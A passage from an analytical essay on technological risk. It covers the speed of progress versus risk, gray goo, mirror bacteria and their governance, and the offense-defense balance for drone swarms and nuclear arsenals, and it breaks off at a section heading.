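Now suppose that having a technology is safe and that all the danger comes from developing it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate proportional to (dA/dt)^ζ, where ζ (zeta) measures how sharply danger rises with speed. The time spent at each level is still proportional to 1/(dA/dt), so each level's contribution to X is proportional to

(dA/dt)^(ζ−1)

If ζ is 1, ten times the speed means ten times the risk per year for a tenth as many years, so the total doesn't change, as with draws from Bostrom's urn. Going faster lowers transition risk if ζ is less than 1 and raises it if ζ is more than 1.

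No one has measured ζ, but several mechanisms could push it above 1.

New technologies can be dangerous in combination. If researchers introduce 10 technologies in the time it takes to test them, there are 45 pairs that might interact badly. If they introduce 100 in the same time, there are 4,950. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the speed of progress, so if most of the risk comes from these pairs, ζ is about 2.

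Some warnings also take a fixed amount of time to appear. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which comes from scaling a technology up, from learning by waiting, which comes with time. A side effect may become visible only after both scaling and waiting. If a material takes 20 years to cause disease, spreading it ten times as fast puts ten times as much of it into buildings before the first patient falls ill. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend that regulators cap how quickly a company can scale up a technology and adjust the cap as they learn more. They prove that, in their model, such a cap gives the best guarantee against the worst case when regulators don't know what the company knows.

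Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, likewise find that gradual adoption is best when society learns about risks over time. If the possible damage is proportional to the gain in productivity, people should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly.

If safety staff and equipment are in short supply, faster progress could increase both the number of experiments and the danger of each one. Inspectors who can properly review ten experiments a year but receive a hundred must skip most of them or rush them all. A superintelligence would remove much of this problem where reviewing consists of thinking, since it could review a hundred proposals as carefully as ten. It would help less where a review depends on a five-year animal study, because faster thinking wouldn't shorten the study.

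A pause can also lead to faster progress afterward, which can lower or raise total risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company whose computing power keeps growing during a pause, so that it advances faster once the pause ends. The model concerns loss of control of AI, but the accounting of risk is the same. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the company later spends less time at the levels with the highest state risk. This result assumes that ζ is 1. If risk rises more than proportionally with speed, the faster progress could do more harm than good.

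In Gan's model, the risk also depends heavily on what people do with extra time. If they stretch development from 18 months to 30 but learn nothing about safety, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points. If safety research is as productive as the main scenario assumes, spending the first year entirely on safety and putting all spare computing power into it afterward cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 2 percent. The scenario relies on expert guesses, so the size of the difference means little, but the direction is plausible.

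Sharing protection has the opposite effect. A network that monitors sewage for new germs costs the same whether one risky experiment is under way or ten, so protection costs less per experiment when experiments happen at the same time. Largely for this reason, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a brief acceleration can lower transition risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1, as long as society already pays for safety and follows the best possible policy. With the values of β and γ from their simulation, the threshold for ζ is 5 instead of 1. They warn that their formula exaggerates the effect, because each laboratory also needs its own protective equipment. A threshold of 5 therefore looks far too high for real laboratories.

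### An example with both kinds of risk

Suppose civilization must make 100 units of progress to reach safety and that it advances at g units a year. State risk is 0.1 percent a year, and transition risk is 0.05 percent × g^ζ a year. The journey takes 100/g years, so

X = (100/g) × (0.001 + 0.0005 × g^ζ) = 0.1/g + 0.05 × g^(ζ−1)

The table gives the chance of completing the journey.

| Units of progress a year (g) | Years needed | ζ = 1 | ζ = 1.5 | ζ = 2 |
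|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 35% | 36% | 37% |
| 1 | 100 | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| 3 | 33 | 92% | 89% | 83% |
| 10 | 10 | 94% | 85% | 60% |

Slowing down tenfold is disastrous whatever ζ is, because state risk has a thousand years to accumulate. Speeding up tenfold helps if ζ is 1, breaks even if it is about 1.45, and does great harm if it is 2. When ζ is 2, the safest speed is about 1.4 units a year, which raises the chance of survival by less than one percentage point over a speed of 1.

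These results depend on the starting numbers. If state risk were ten times higher, at 1 percent a year, a tenfold speedup would raise the odds of survival from 35 percent to 55 percent, even with ζ at 2. People who think state risk is already high therefore have more reason to favor faster progress.

### From "faster is safer" to a safest speed

The argument that faster progress lowers risk has become more careful. In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) modeled a society that divides its effort between consumer goods and safety goods. In this model, faster growth raised risk at first but improved the odds of survival in the long run. An earlier draft had added that catastrophe might be impossible to avoid if risk grew strongly with the size of the economy and research quickly became less productive. The 2024 version, written with Trammell, introduced the derivation based on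 technology levels, added transition risk, and concluded that acceleration usually lowers total risk.

In the current (December 2025) version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead ask which growth rate minimizes risk. They find that it is "typically positive and may easily be high." Below that rate, faster progress increases consumption and reduces risk, so there is no trade-off between consumption and safety.

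According to a passage of the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, the safest growth rate may be finite if the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

2PM concludes from the paper that people can only outrun risk, but the passage it quotes doesn't go that far. In the example above with ζ at 2, the safest speed is positive, as the theory requires, yet going ten times that fast cuts the chance of survival from 86 percent to 60 percent. The theory gives a strong reason not to stop forever, but it can't show whether a century of progress in a decade is faster or slower than the safest speed without estimates of ζ and today's state risk.

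### How much risk growth is worth

Jones had earlier studied when growth is worth its dangers. In a 2016 model that resembles Russian roulette, each new technology carries a fixed chance of catastrophe, so ζ is 1 and the speed of progress doesn't affect total risk. But society can avoid the remaining risk by no longer developing new technologies, and if γ is greater than 1, it should eventually stop, because more consumption will no longer be worth the risk of developing another one.

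Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) applies similar reasoning to AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to the newsletter article *AI acceleration* (Faster, please!), Jones finds that even infinite wealth might not justify the gamble for very risk-averse people, though they might accept much more risk if AI also lengthened their lives. Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion about consumption. When γ is greater than 1, there is a limit to how much good extra wealth can do, and a planner acting for everyone would pay a great deal to lower extinction risk and might prefer not to develop the AI at all.

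Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that models of this kind treat stopping as perfectly safe. Bostrom (2026) makes the same point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and expects the background risk to grow as other powerful technologies appear. He argues that developing superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The comparison fits people who will die of old age without better medicine, who are the people his paper considers. It fits civilization as a whole less well, because civilization might last a few decades or ten thousand years without superintelligence.

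### Whether superintelligence should come first

All these models treat technology as a single quantity, but the order in which particular technologies arrive also matters. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that it might be better to develop superintelligence before other very dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence could help people through the later transitions or find ways to avoid them. If the other technologies come first, people face those transitions without its help and still have the transition to superintelligence ahead of them.

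In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that each year of delay in building superintelligence would give researchers time to lower the risk from it by about 1 percentage point. By that estimate, delay is worthwhile unless it adds more than 1 percentage point a year to other risks. Natural disasters such as asteroid strikes pose a risk of only about 0.0001 percent a year, so the case for hurrying depends on the risks from human inventions, especially in synthetic biology and nanotechnology.

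McAleese reasons that an aligned superintelligence will pose no danger itself and will be able to eliminate all further risks. The first claim is true by assumption here, at least with regard to the machine's goals. The second doesn't follow, because the superintelligence would also make the dangerous technologies arrive sooner.

Superintelligence could lower total risk even if it makes a dangerous technology arrive earlier. If the technology carries a 4 percent transition risk, people face the same 4 percent whether it arrives in 2035 or 2135, and they are better off with a superintelligence's help if it can cut that risk to 1 percent. But many more such technologies may then arrive within a lifetime.

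Suppose that without superintelligence people would develop three of these technologies in the next century, each with an independent 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total chance of catastrophe would be about 11.5 percent. If superintelligence brings thirty of them within that century and safety doesn't improve, the total would be about 71 percent. To keep the total at 11.5 percent, superintelligence would have to cut the risk of each to about 0.4 percent.

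The comparison looks better for superintelligence over a longer period. If people would have developed all thirty technologies anyway over a thousand years, then reducing the risk from each one lowers the total. So the argument holds for someone who accepts the technological completion conjecture and cares about the whole future. It is much weaker for someone who cares mostly about the next century, or who thinks people would never have found many of the thirty without superintelligence.

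Faster development makes the test harder to pass if ζ is above 1. With ζ at 2, developing the technologies ten times as fast makes each of them ten times as risky, so the superintelligence has to cut that risk more than tenfold to improve on what people could have managed alone.

A protector that controlled research could avoid much of this by choosing a different pace for each technology. Bostrom describes a model by Damon Binder in which it is best to delay a risky step until its risk is falling no faster than background risk accumulates. If an experiment has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and another year of preparation would lower that to 1.5 percent, waiting removes about five times as much risk as it adds when background risk is 0.1 percent a year. The protector could keep developing vaccines in the meantime. If it doesn't control research, a rival laboratory can run the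 experiment during that year, at the full 2 percent risk.

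## Self-replicating machines and organisms

Technologies that copy themselves would leave a protector the least room for error. The damage bombs can do grows roughly in proportion to their number, but a replicator that can feed itself outdoors makes more of itself, so a speck could eventually do as much harm as a truckload. The harm could also be accidental, because a single escape from a laboratory might be enough.

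### Sixty doublings

A population that starts with mass *m* and keeps doubling reaches mass *M* after log₂(*M*/*m*) doublings. The mass of life on Earth is on the order of 10¹⁵ kg, or 10¹⁸ grams, so one gram of replicators would need about 60 doublings to match it. Starting with a kilogram would save only ten doublings.

Nearly all of the growth in mass comes in the last few doublings. Suppose people first notice the replicators when they reach a billion kilograms, a millionth of the mass of life. Only 20 more doublings would then bring them to the mass of all life. If the population doubles once a day, it grows unnoticed for 40 days, and people then have 20 days to respond. Detectors a thousand times as sensitive would give them only ten more days.

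This calculation leaves out limits that ordinary bacteria face. The fastest bacteria double every 15 to 20 minutes, so a gram of them could in theory match the mass of all life in under a day. In practice they run out of food, and viruses and other microbes kill them. A colony also uses up the food at its center, after which only the bacteria near the edge can multiply, so the colony grows much more slowly than exponentially. To spread further, they need wind, water or an animal to carry them. Replicators also give off heat as they copy themselves, which limits their growth if there are enough of them.

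### Gray goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined molecular-scale machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Tough, omnivorous versions might outcompete real bacteria and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days." Drexler called this the gray goo problem.

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, estimated how fast self-replicating machines could consume living matter. The smallest workable machine might have about 70 million atoms and copy itself in 100 seconds. If food were always within reach, its descendants could consume the biosphere in about two hours. Wind would take nearly a month to carry them around the world from a single release point, though an attacker could shorten this by releasing them in many places. Shortages of particular elements would also slow them down, since known designs need a far higher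 proportion of sulfur than living things contain, which might make each copy take up to 41 times as long.

Waste heat is a more serious limit. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of machinery releases 100 megajoules. To keep Earth's average temperature from rising above 27°C, the machines could double freely only until they reached about 0.001 percent of the mass of life. The remaining 17 doublings would take less than half an hour at full speed, but about seven months under the heat limit. Machines that warmed the planet by only 4°C would need about 20 months to finish. Even if they heated the surface to the boiling point of water, the last doubling alone would take about 12 days.

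Replicators of this kind would therefore have to be slow or conspicuous. Freitas proposes that satellites watch the whole Earth in infrared for unexplained hot spots, while other instruments sample the soil, sea and air. The most ambitious proposal would use tiny machines to inspect every cell on Earth, apart from bacteria, about once a year. They would take up about 1,000 cubic meters in total and use 10 gigawatts, the output of roughly ten large power stations. Freitas also calls for an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and replicate on their own.

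The heat limit depends on how efficient the machines are. Drexler has suggested that releasing only 0.1 megajoules of heat per kilogram may be possible in theory. In that case the last doubling could take under 20 minutes without boiling any water. Freitas knew of no design that could do this, and the chemistry of living things is far less efficient. But someone might find such a design during a technology explosion, so people can't count on waste heat to give them months of warning.

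"Gray dust," airborne machines that would live on sunlight and carbon from the air, would give much less warning even without better efficiency. Freitas calculated that their descendants could cover the sky in two days. Current instruments would detect them only 3.5 hours before the sky was covered, when they blocked about 1 percent of sunlight. By the same arithmetic, sensors a million times more sensitive would extend the warning to about 14 hours.

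Once gray dust had darkened the sky, its machines would shade one another and their growth would stop accelerating. Freitas describes a fleet of non-replicating defensive machines that could then sweep the entire atmosphere with fine nets in about 24 hours. But each of a million sites around the world would need its own 88 kg supply of these machines. Freitas concludes that vigilant monitoring would allow an effective defense in every case he examined. For gray dust, this is true only if the defender has already distributed technology as advanced as the attacker's. If the dangerous machines came first, the world would be exposed until somebody had built the defensive fleet.

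In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) trace concern about replicators to a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson. Like Kurzweil, they expect a ban on replicator research to fail, and they add that a ban would mostly delay the responsible groups who might otherwise build defenses.

### Drexler's retreat

Drexler came to regret the term "gray goo." In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that fear of runaway machines had crowded out discussion of more serious issues, such as strategic competition between countries. The article introduced *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a paper written with Chris Phoenix, which argues that molecular manufacturing doesn't need machines that replicate on their own. Fixed equipment in something like a desktop factory would be simpler and more efficient. Such a factory could make parts for more factories,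 so production could still grow exponentially, but it couldn't spread through the environment on its own because it would depend on people for power, materials and instructions.

This makes an accident much less likely, because a machine that forages in the wild and digests whatever it finds would be far harder to design than a factory and would have no commercial use. Freitas had also thought that such machines would take a long, deliberate effort to build and were very unlikely to arise by chance. Neither argument rules out someone building them as a weapon.

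Other weapons might come before gray goo. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list reply from May 2000, predicted that the first military uses of molecular manufacturing would be better aircraft and mass-produced nuclear weapons. Even if Freitas was right about everything, people would have to survive these weapons before they had to worry about gray goo.

All of this assumes that machines could build large objects with every atom in its designed position, which is called atomically precise manufacturing. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that chemistry rules out replicating machines much more capable than living cells. Drexler disagreed, and they never settled the matter. In 2004, Britain's Royal Society judged self-replicating machines too remote a prospect to concern regulators. Living cells prove that molecular machinery can copy itself, but not that machines made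 of diamond-like materials could do so, let alone consume everything around them. Researchers can move single atoms with the tip of a microscope, but nobody is known to have built a general-purpose assembler.

A superintelligence might discover that Smalley was right, in which case gray goo would no longer be a concern. If Drexler was right, the superintelligence could shorten the time until somebody builds an assembler, since much of the remaining work is design.

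### Mirror bacteria

Scientists have better reasons to think that a mirror bacterium is possible. Many molecules have a property called chirality, which means they come in two forms that are mirror images of each other and, like a left and a right hand, cannot be turned to match. Every known organism makes its DNA and RNA from "right-handed" building blocks and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite form of each. In isolation it should work exactly as its ordinary counterpart does, because its parts would still fit one another. It would be dangerous because its molecules would fit poorly with those of all other living things.

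In December 2024, 38 scientists described this danger in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024). They begin with the immune system, which recognizes germs largely by the shapes of their molecules. To start making antibodies, for example, the body usually has to cut up a germ's proteins and display the pieces. In experiments, enzymes had trouble cutting mirror proteins, and the proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies.

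Bacteria constantly get into the body through small breaks in the skin and the linings of the gut and lungs. In a healthy person or animal, the immune system usually kills them. If the immune system barely responded to mirror bacteria, they could multiply inside the body until they killed the host. Mirror bacteria might need no special adaptation to their host, so the same bacterium might infect people, livestock, wild animals and crops.

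Predators might fail to control mirror bacteria outdoors. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Most of the antibiotics from competing microbes might not work either. Much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria, so they would have trouble using it. But some nutrients have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think many environments contain enough of these for common kinds of bacteria to grow.

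The scientists can't rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops could protect some places, but nobody could deploy them throughout the world's soils and oceans before the bacteria spread and diversified. The scientists therefore recommend that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They would allow most research on individual mirror molecules, which might make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

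The group included researchers who had long hoped to make mirror bacteria, and most of its members doubted the danger at first, so they are unlikely to have exaggerated it to promote their own work. They could still be wrong about how mirror bacteria would fare in a forest, since no such organism has ever existed.

If they are right, mirror bacteria could be deadly at a far smaller mass than gray goo, because a germ only has to kill its host, while gray goo does its damage by consuming living matter. If one gram of mirror bacteria were enough to kill a person (a figure chosen only for illustration), killing all eight billion people would take 8,000 metric tons, less than a hundred-millionth of the mass of life. An alarm that went off at a millionth of the mass of life would be far too late, and a population that small would not noticeably warm the planet. People would more likely find out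 from sick patients, dying animals or failing crops.

### Who disagrees

AAI (2025), the American Association of Immunologists, reports an objection from the chemist David Perrin, who thinks the danger is inflated. Perrin cites the abilities of immune systems, the role of virulence factors (the tools bacteria use to harm their hosts), and existing drugs. Perrin is partly right about drugs, because some antibiotics have no handedness and might work on mirror bacteria, but they would help patients and farm animals much more than wildlife. The argument from virulence factors depends on the immune system still working, because a bacterium that meets no resistance may not need them.

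Another objection is that mirror bacteria would starve because they couldn't use ordinary food. Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life* describes a study that finds they would struggle in nature for this reason. Other researchers reply that the study may underestimate the risk. If the modelers are right, mirror bacteria might still infect people but would not take over ecosystems, and the worst case would be much less likely. A model alone can't settle this, because the answer depends on how much usable food real soil, water and animals contain, and on how the bacteria would evolve.

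Experts at a workshop in September 2025 also disagreed. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), participants said much of the evidence needed to assess the threat was missing. They did not know how quickly an immune system would respond to mirror cells or whether predators would eat them. One participant thought it was too early to identify ways of reducing the risk. Another noted that data on survival in the wild come only from organisms that exist today, although the fossil record is full of organisms that died out. Scientists may therefore overestimate how easily a new kind of organism could establish itself.

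These are good reasons to doubt the worst case, but they don't show that creating mirror bacteria would be safe. Even a small chance of killing everyone would outweigh the modest benefits. According to Smithsonian magazine, Adamala told *Nature* that ordinary biology could achieve anything that mirror biology could. Researchers can also make mirror molecules for medicines without mirror bacteria.

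The chemist Ting Zhu, whom Smithsonian magazine also quotes, warns that mirror molecules themselves could be toxic or become lasting pollutants. That could be serious, but a molecule that doesn't copy itself does harm in proportion to how much people make. If it proved dangerous, they could stop making it before it spread everywhere.

### The response since 2024

The first warning about mirror life came in 1992, when a team announced the first mirror-image protein. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* recounts that chemists at Purdue University then pointed out that escaped mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. Yet in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million for work toward synthetic mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A thorough study of the danger came only five years later. A protector could probably do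 most of that study soon after the first warning, and it would have a strong reason to do so before funding the work.

Scientists responded quickly to the 2024 article. According to Think Global Health, all known work toward mirror bacteria has stopped, and nearly 100 people signed a statement against creating mirror life after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports further discussions at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester. This restraint was easier than many other kinds because the people who gave up the work were few and had become convinced that it might kill them.

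In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief for the Secretary-General, called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and those of mirror molecules low. It proposed a global forum to set red lines well before anyone could make a mirror organism. The board can only advise governments. Synthetic biologist Kate Adamala wants a treaty that bans mirror cells worldwide.

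*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), published in July by the research organization RAND, argues that prevention has to come before the first mirror organism exists, because containment may become impossible as soon as one is created. Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable warning signs. Some scientists might go ahead because they doubt the danger or think they can control it, and a government might want a weapon. The report therefore recommends that the United States work openly with China and promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so. The United States would give up little military advantage by making that promise, since a weapon that can spread everywhere would also kill the people of the country that released it.

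In *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, Nield (2026) reported in November on a possible way to detect mirror life. This method could help inspectors check laboratories and might give earlier warning of an escape. But if mirror bacteria were already multiplying in soil and wild animals, detecting them would not provide a way to remove them.

### What a protector's research would change

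A protector could make accidents with molecular machines rare by designing factories that can't gather raw materials from their surroundings. Nobody has a similarly convincing way to make mirror bacteria safe. Scientists could make them depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but Adamala and colleagues point out that evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and that another group could remove it on purpose. Laboratory accidents happen even in high-security facilities. A protector could run such a facility more carefully than people do, but it would have to keep doing so for as long as the bacteria existed, and it would gain very little by making them.

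Evolution has had billions of years to produce an organism that eats everything, and it hasn't. This is some reassurance about gray goo, because it suggests that being omnivorous, tough and fast all at once is difficult, although evolution has never used diamond as a building material. The absence of mirror bacteria, however, is little evidence that they would fail. Evolution works in small steps and can't reverse all of an organism's molecules at once, so it could not have produced mirror bacteria even if they would flourish.

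Faster research could help a good deal with defense against molecular machines. The knowledge needed to build dangerous replicators can also be used to build inspection machines, and a protector that led the field could put these in place before anyone else could build a replicator. Deployment would cause much of the delay, but manufacturing the machines would be quick if desktop factories worked as Drexler expects. Getting permission to put them in every country, farm and human body might be the difficult part. Bill Joy's fear that such a shield might attack what it was supposed to protect would also be a reason to test it slowly.

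Faster research would help most with understanding mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues suggest studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and developing ways to detect mirror organisms, neither of which requires making one. A protector could do this work thoroughly and might find that the danger is much smaller than Adamala and colleagues fear. If the danger is real, the protector could develop better protection for people. Ultraviolet light, heat and bleach don't depend on handedness, so they would also kill mirror bacteria in buildings and on equipment. Forests and oceans would need a defense that spreads by itself. Mirror versions of the viruses that attack bacteria are one candidate, but ordinary viruses have never wiped out ordinary bacteria, and Adamala and colleagues don't expect mirror ones to stop the spread.

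A ban on mirror life would also sacrifice less than a ban on molecular machines. Freitas and Merkle's objection that a ban holds back the defenders is strong for molecular machines, because attack and defense use much the same technology. It is weak for mirror life, since nobody needs a mirror bacterium to study the danger or to make medicines. A protector that controlled research could therefore choose never to make one.

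If a superintelligence didn't control research, its discoveries might make it easier for others to create mirror bacteria. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* estimates that creating them would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars, and Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) gives the same range of years. The time and expense are a safeguard. Adamala and colleagues want rules that leave several difficult, costly and slow steps in the way of anyone who tries, and cheap superintelligent help would make those steps easier, cheaper and faster.

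If the relevant research ran ten times as fast, 10 to 30 years would become one to three. The time needed to grow cells and run experiments would probably prevent a speedup that large, but even a smaller one would leave governments much less time to agree on a ban. Kalra and colleagues already advise starting on laws, treaties and talks with other countries in parallel, because each takes so long. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect almost three years after countries first signed it.

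## New weapons and the cost of defending against them

Most weapons don't copy themselves, so an attacker has to pay for each one and a defender has to pay to stop it. The offense-defense balance compares these two costs. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million to overcome defenses worth $1 million, the balance is 3:1, which favors the defender, while a balance of 1:3 would favor the attacker.

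Even for the same weapon, the balance between the costs of attack and defense depends on the attacker's goal. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, an essay on defensive technology, describes a hypothetical country that must spend three times as much as its neighbor to seize half of the neighbor's territory. To seize all of it, the country would only have to match the neighbor's spending, because the neighbor has too few people to defend every part. With weapons of mass destruction, the larger goal may instead be the harder one. An attacker may be able to destroy one city for far less than it costs to protect every city, but killing everyone may cost far more than keeping a few people alive.

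A weapon's danger also depends on how much harm one use does and how many people or governments can use it. Suppose there are two hypothetical weapons. A million people can make the first, which kills 10,000 people per use, and one in 100,000 of them uses it each year. That means ten attacks and 100,000 deaths a year. Only nine governments have the second, which kills a billion people per use, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of using it in a given year. The average toll is 9 million deaths a year, but in about 99 years out of 100 nobody dies. A defense that stops 99 percent of attacks would cut both average tolls a hundredfold. Defenders can learn from the attacks that get through with the first weapon, but they may get no practice against the second.

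Whether anyone can afford such a defense depends on how much it costs relative to the attack. If defense costs $100 for every dollar spent on an attack, a group that spends $10 million can force everyone else to spend $1 billion.

### When more spending helps the attacker

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the balance often changes when both sides double their spending, which a single ratio doesn't capture. In one of the paper's models, an army tries to break through a front with ten places to attack. Suppose at most 10,000 soldiers can usefully fight at each place, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender there. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its soldiers evenly, while the attacker packs as many soldiers as it can into a few places.

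| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each place | Places attacked | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0 |

When two armies are small, the defender can't guard every point, so the attacker gains at first as both sides grow. Eventually the defender has enough soldiers to guard every point, and no attackers get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of software flaws and consider it a useful starting assumption for many kinds of conflict. They illustrate it with the Normandy landings of 1944, when the Allies used disinformation to make Germany guard many possible landing sites. If both sides' forces had been much larger, Germany might have been able to hold every site.

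Defense wins in the end in this model because a fully covered place is safe and the defender can eventually cover every place. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever achieve such complete coverage against missiles. Interceptors sometimes miss, and if a defender tried to fill the sky with them they would get in each other's way. In a standard model, the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

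where A is the number of attacking missiles, D is the number of interceptors, P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and Q is the chance that a missile hits if nothing stops it. Suppose that P is 90 percent, Q is 1 and each side fires the same number. Then one missile in ten gets through, which means one hit from 10 missiles and 100 hits from 1,000. To keep the expected number of hits at 0.1, the defender needs two interceptors per missile against 10 missiles and four per missile against 1,000. A hundred times as many missiles therefore call for two hundred times as many interceptors.

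The invasion model also assumes that the number of places to attack stays fixed, which is unlikely in a technology explosion. Suppose new weapons open ten more places to attack after both armies have reached 50,000. The defender now has only 2,500 soldiers at each place, and 25,000 attackers break through. More spending may eventually favor defense against known attacks, but that won't help much if new kinds of attack keep arriving before the defender has covered the old ones.

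### Drone swarms

Engineers can already build winged drones the size of a bumblebee. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a lethal drone with a battery, a receiver and a small payload could be the size of a large beetle. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one such drone for each person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar, and infer that someone might be able to build that many quickly and in secret.

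They allow each drone a box of 4 by 4 by 2 centimeters but miscalculate its volume as 16 cubic centimeters instead of 32. Their 10 billion drones would therefore need about 320,000 cubic meters, while their hangar holds about 260,000. Eight billion drones, one for each person alive, would just about fit if there were no gaps between them.

The error hardly matters, because storage volume is a poor measure of feasibility. A half-milliliter dose of vaccine for everyone on Earth would take up less than 2 percent of the same hangar, yet getting a dose to everyone is still very hard. The small volume does mean that a finished stockpile would be easy to hide. But a production line that finished one drone every second would take about 250 years to make eight billion, so an attacker who wanted them in three months would need a thousand such lines. A beetle-sized battery wouldn't carry a drone far,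 so trucks, ships or aircraft would have to bring the drones close to nearly everyone on Earth, and each drone would then have to find its target. Automated factories could solve the production problem, but large factories and deliveries to every country would be harder to hide than a hangar.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that a swarm currently costs much less to build than to defend against. Garfinkel and Dafoe, whom they cite, are more cautious about the long run. They expect larger swarms to help attackers at first. Defensive drones might later fill the airspace around a target, since they can hover, coordinate and destroy several attackers in turn, but they call this outcome "plausible but far from certain."

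As of November 2026, swarming weapons were still not fully mature, according to *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Most of the evidence about defending against them therefore comes from simulations. In *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense*, Allen (2026) simulated drones protecting a valuable target from a swarm that could dodge. Tactics that treated the attackers as intelligent opponents raised the chance of stopping all of them from 94.6 percent to 96.8 percent. Even with these tactics, the chance of at least one drone getting through over 20 independent attacks would still be 48 percent, down from 67 percent.

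Small technical details can greatly change how many drones a defense needs. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) estimates that defenders need about two drones for each effective attacker. But if the defenders' weapons have too short a range, the attacking swarm becomes 10 to 100 times as effective. Stopping 50 drones could then take 1,000 to 10,000 defenders instead of 100. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) modeled up to 70 defenders against 50 attackers and found that the defense went abruptly from failure to success as the number of defenders rose. Because of thresholds like these, nobody can say much about whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage with drones that don't exist yet.

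All three simulations concern a single battle, but a country has many targets to defend. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the "many-to-one" problem. Suppose an attacker has a million drones and could send them all to any one of 1,000 cities. If defenders need two drones for each attacking drone, they would have to keep two million at every city, or two billion in all, unless they could move them between cities in time.

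An attacker who wants to kill everyone needs a drone swarm to succeed everywhere, including in mines, submarines and polar stations, while humanity survives if a few communities hold out. Drones also can't spread from one victim to the next as a disease does. A swarm could plausibly kill millions of people, but it would be a poor way to cause extinction unless its owner also controlled most of the world and had time to hunt down survivors.

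### Larger nuclear arsenals

Between 1925 and the 1980s, the destructive power of the world's explosives rose about ten-thousandfold, mostly because of nuclear weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an industrial base many times larger could build an arsenal many times larger. States would not necessarily choose to build one. The number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to just over 12,000 now, even though the world economy has grown. Industrial growth would matter most if rivals were already in an arms race, since they could build far more weapons before running out of money.

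A larger arsenal would make extinction more plausible. In the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes how a small team tried to work out whether an AI could cause human extinction. The team concluded that today's warheads probably couldn't kill everyone, even if someone launched all of them, because people are too numerous and too widely dispersed. But an arsenal a thousand times larger would have 12 million warheads, or about one for every 12 square kilometers of land.

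MacAskill and Moorhouse also think a catastrophic nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, is unlikely with today's arsenals but much more likely with vastly larger ones. But more warheads can't increase the smoke indefinitely, because each city has only so much to burn. Vermeer's team judged that even bombs aimed at the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. A richer world might have more to burn, but direct blasts and fallout seem a stronger reason to worry about millions of warheads.

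### Defenses that invite attack

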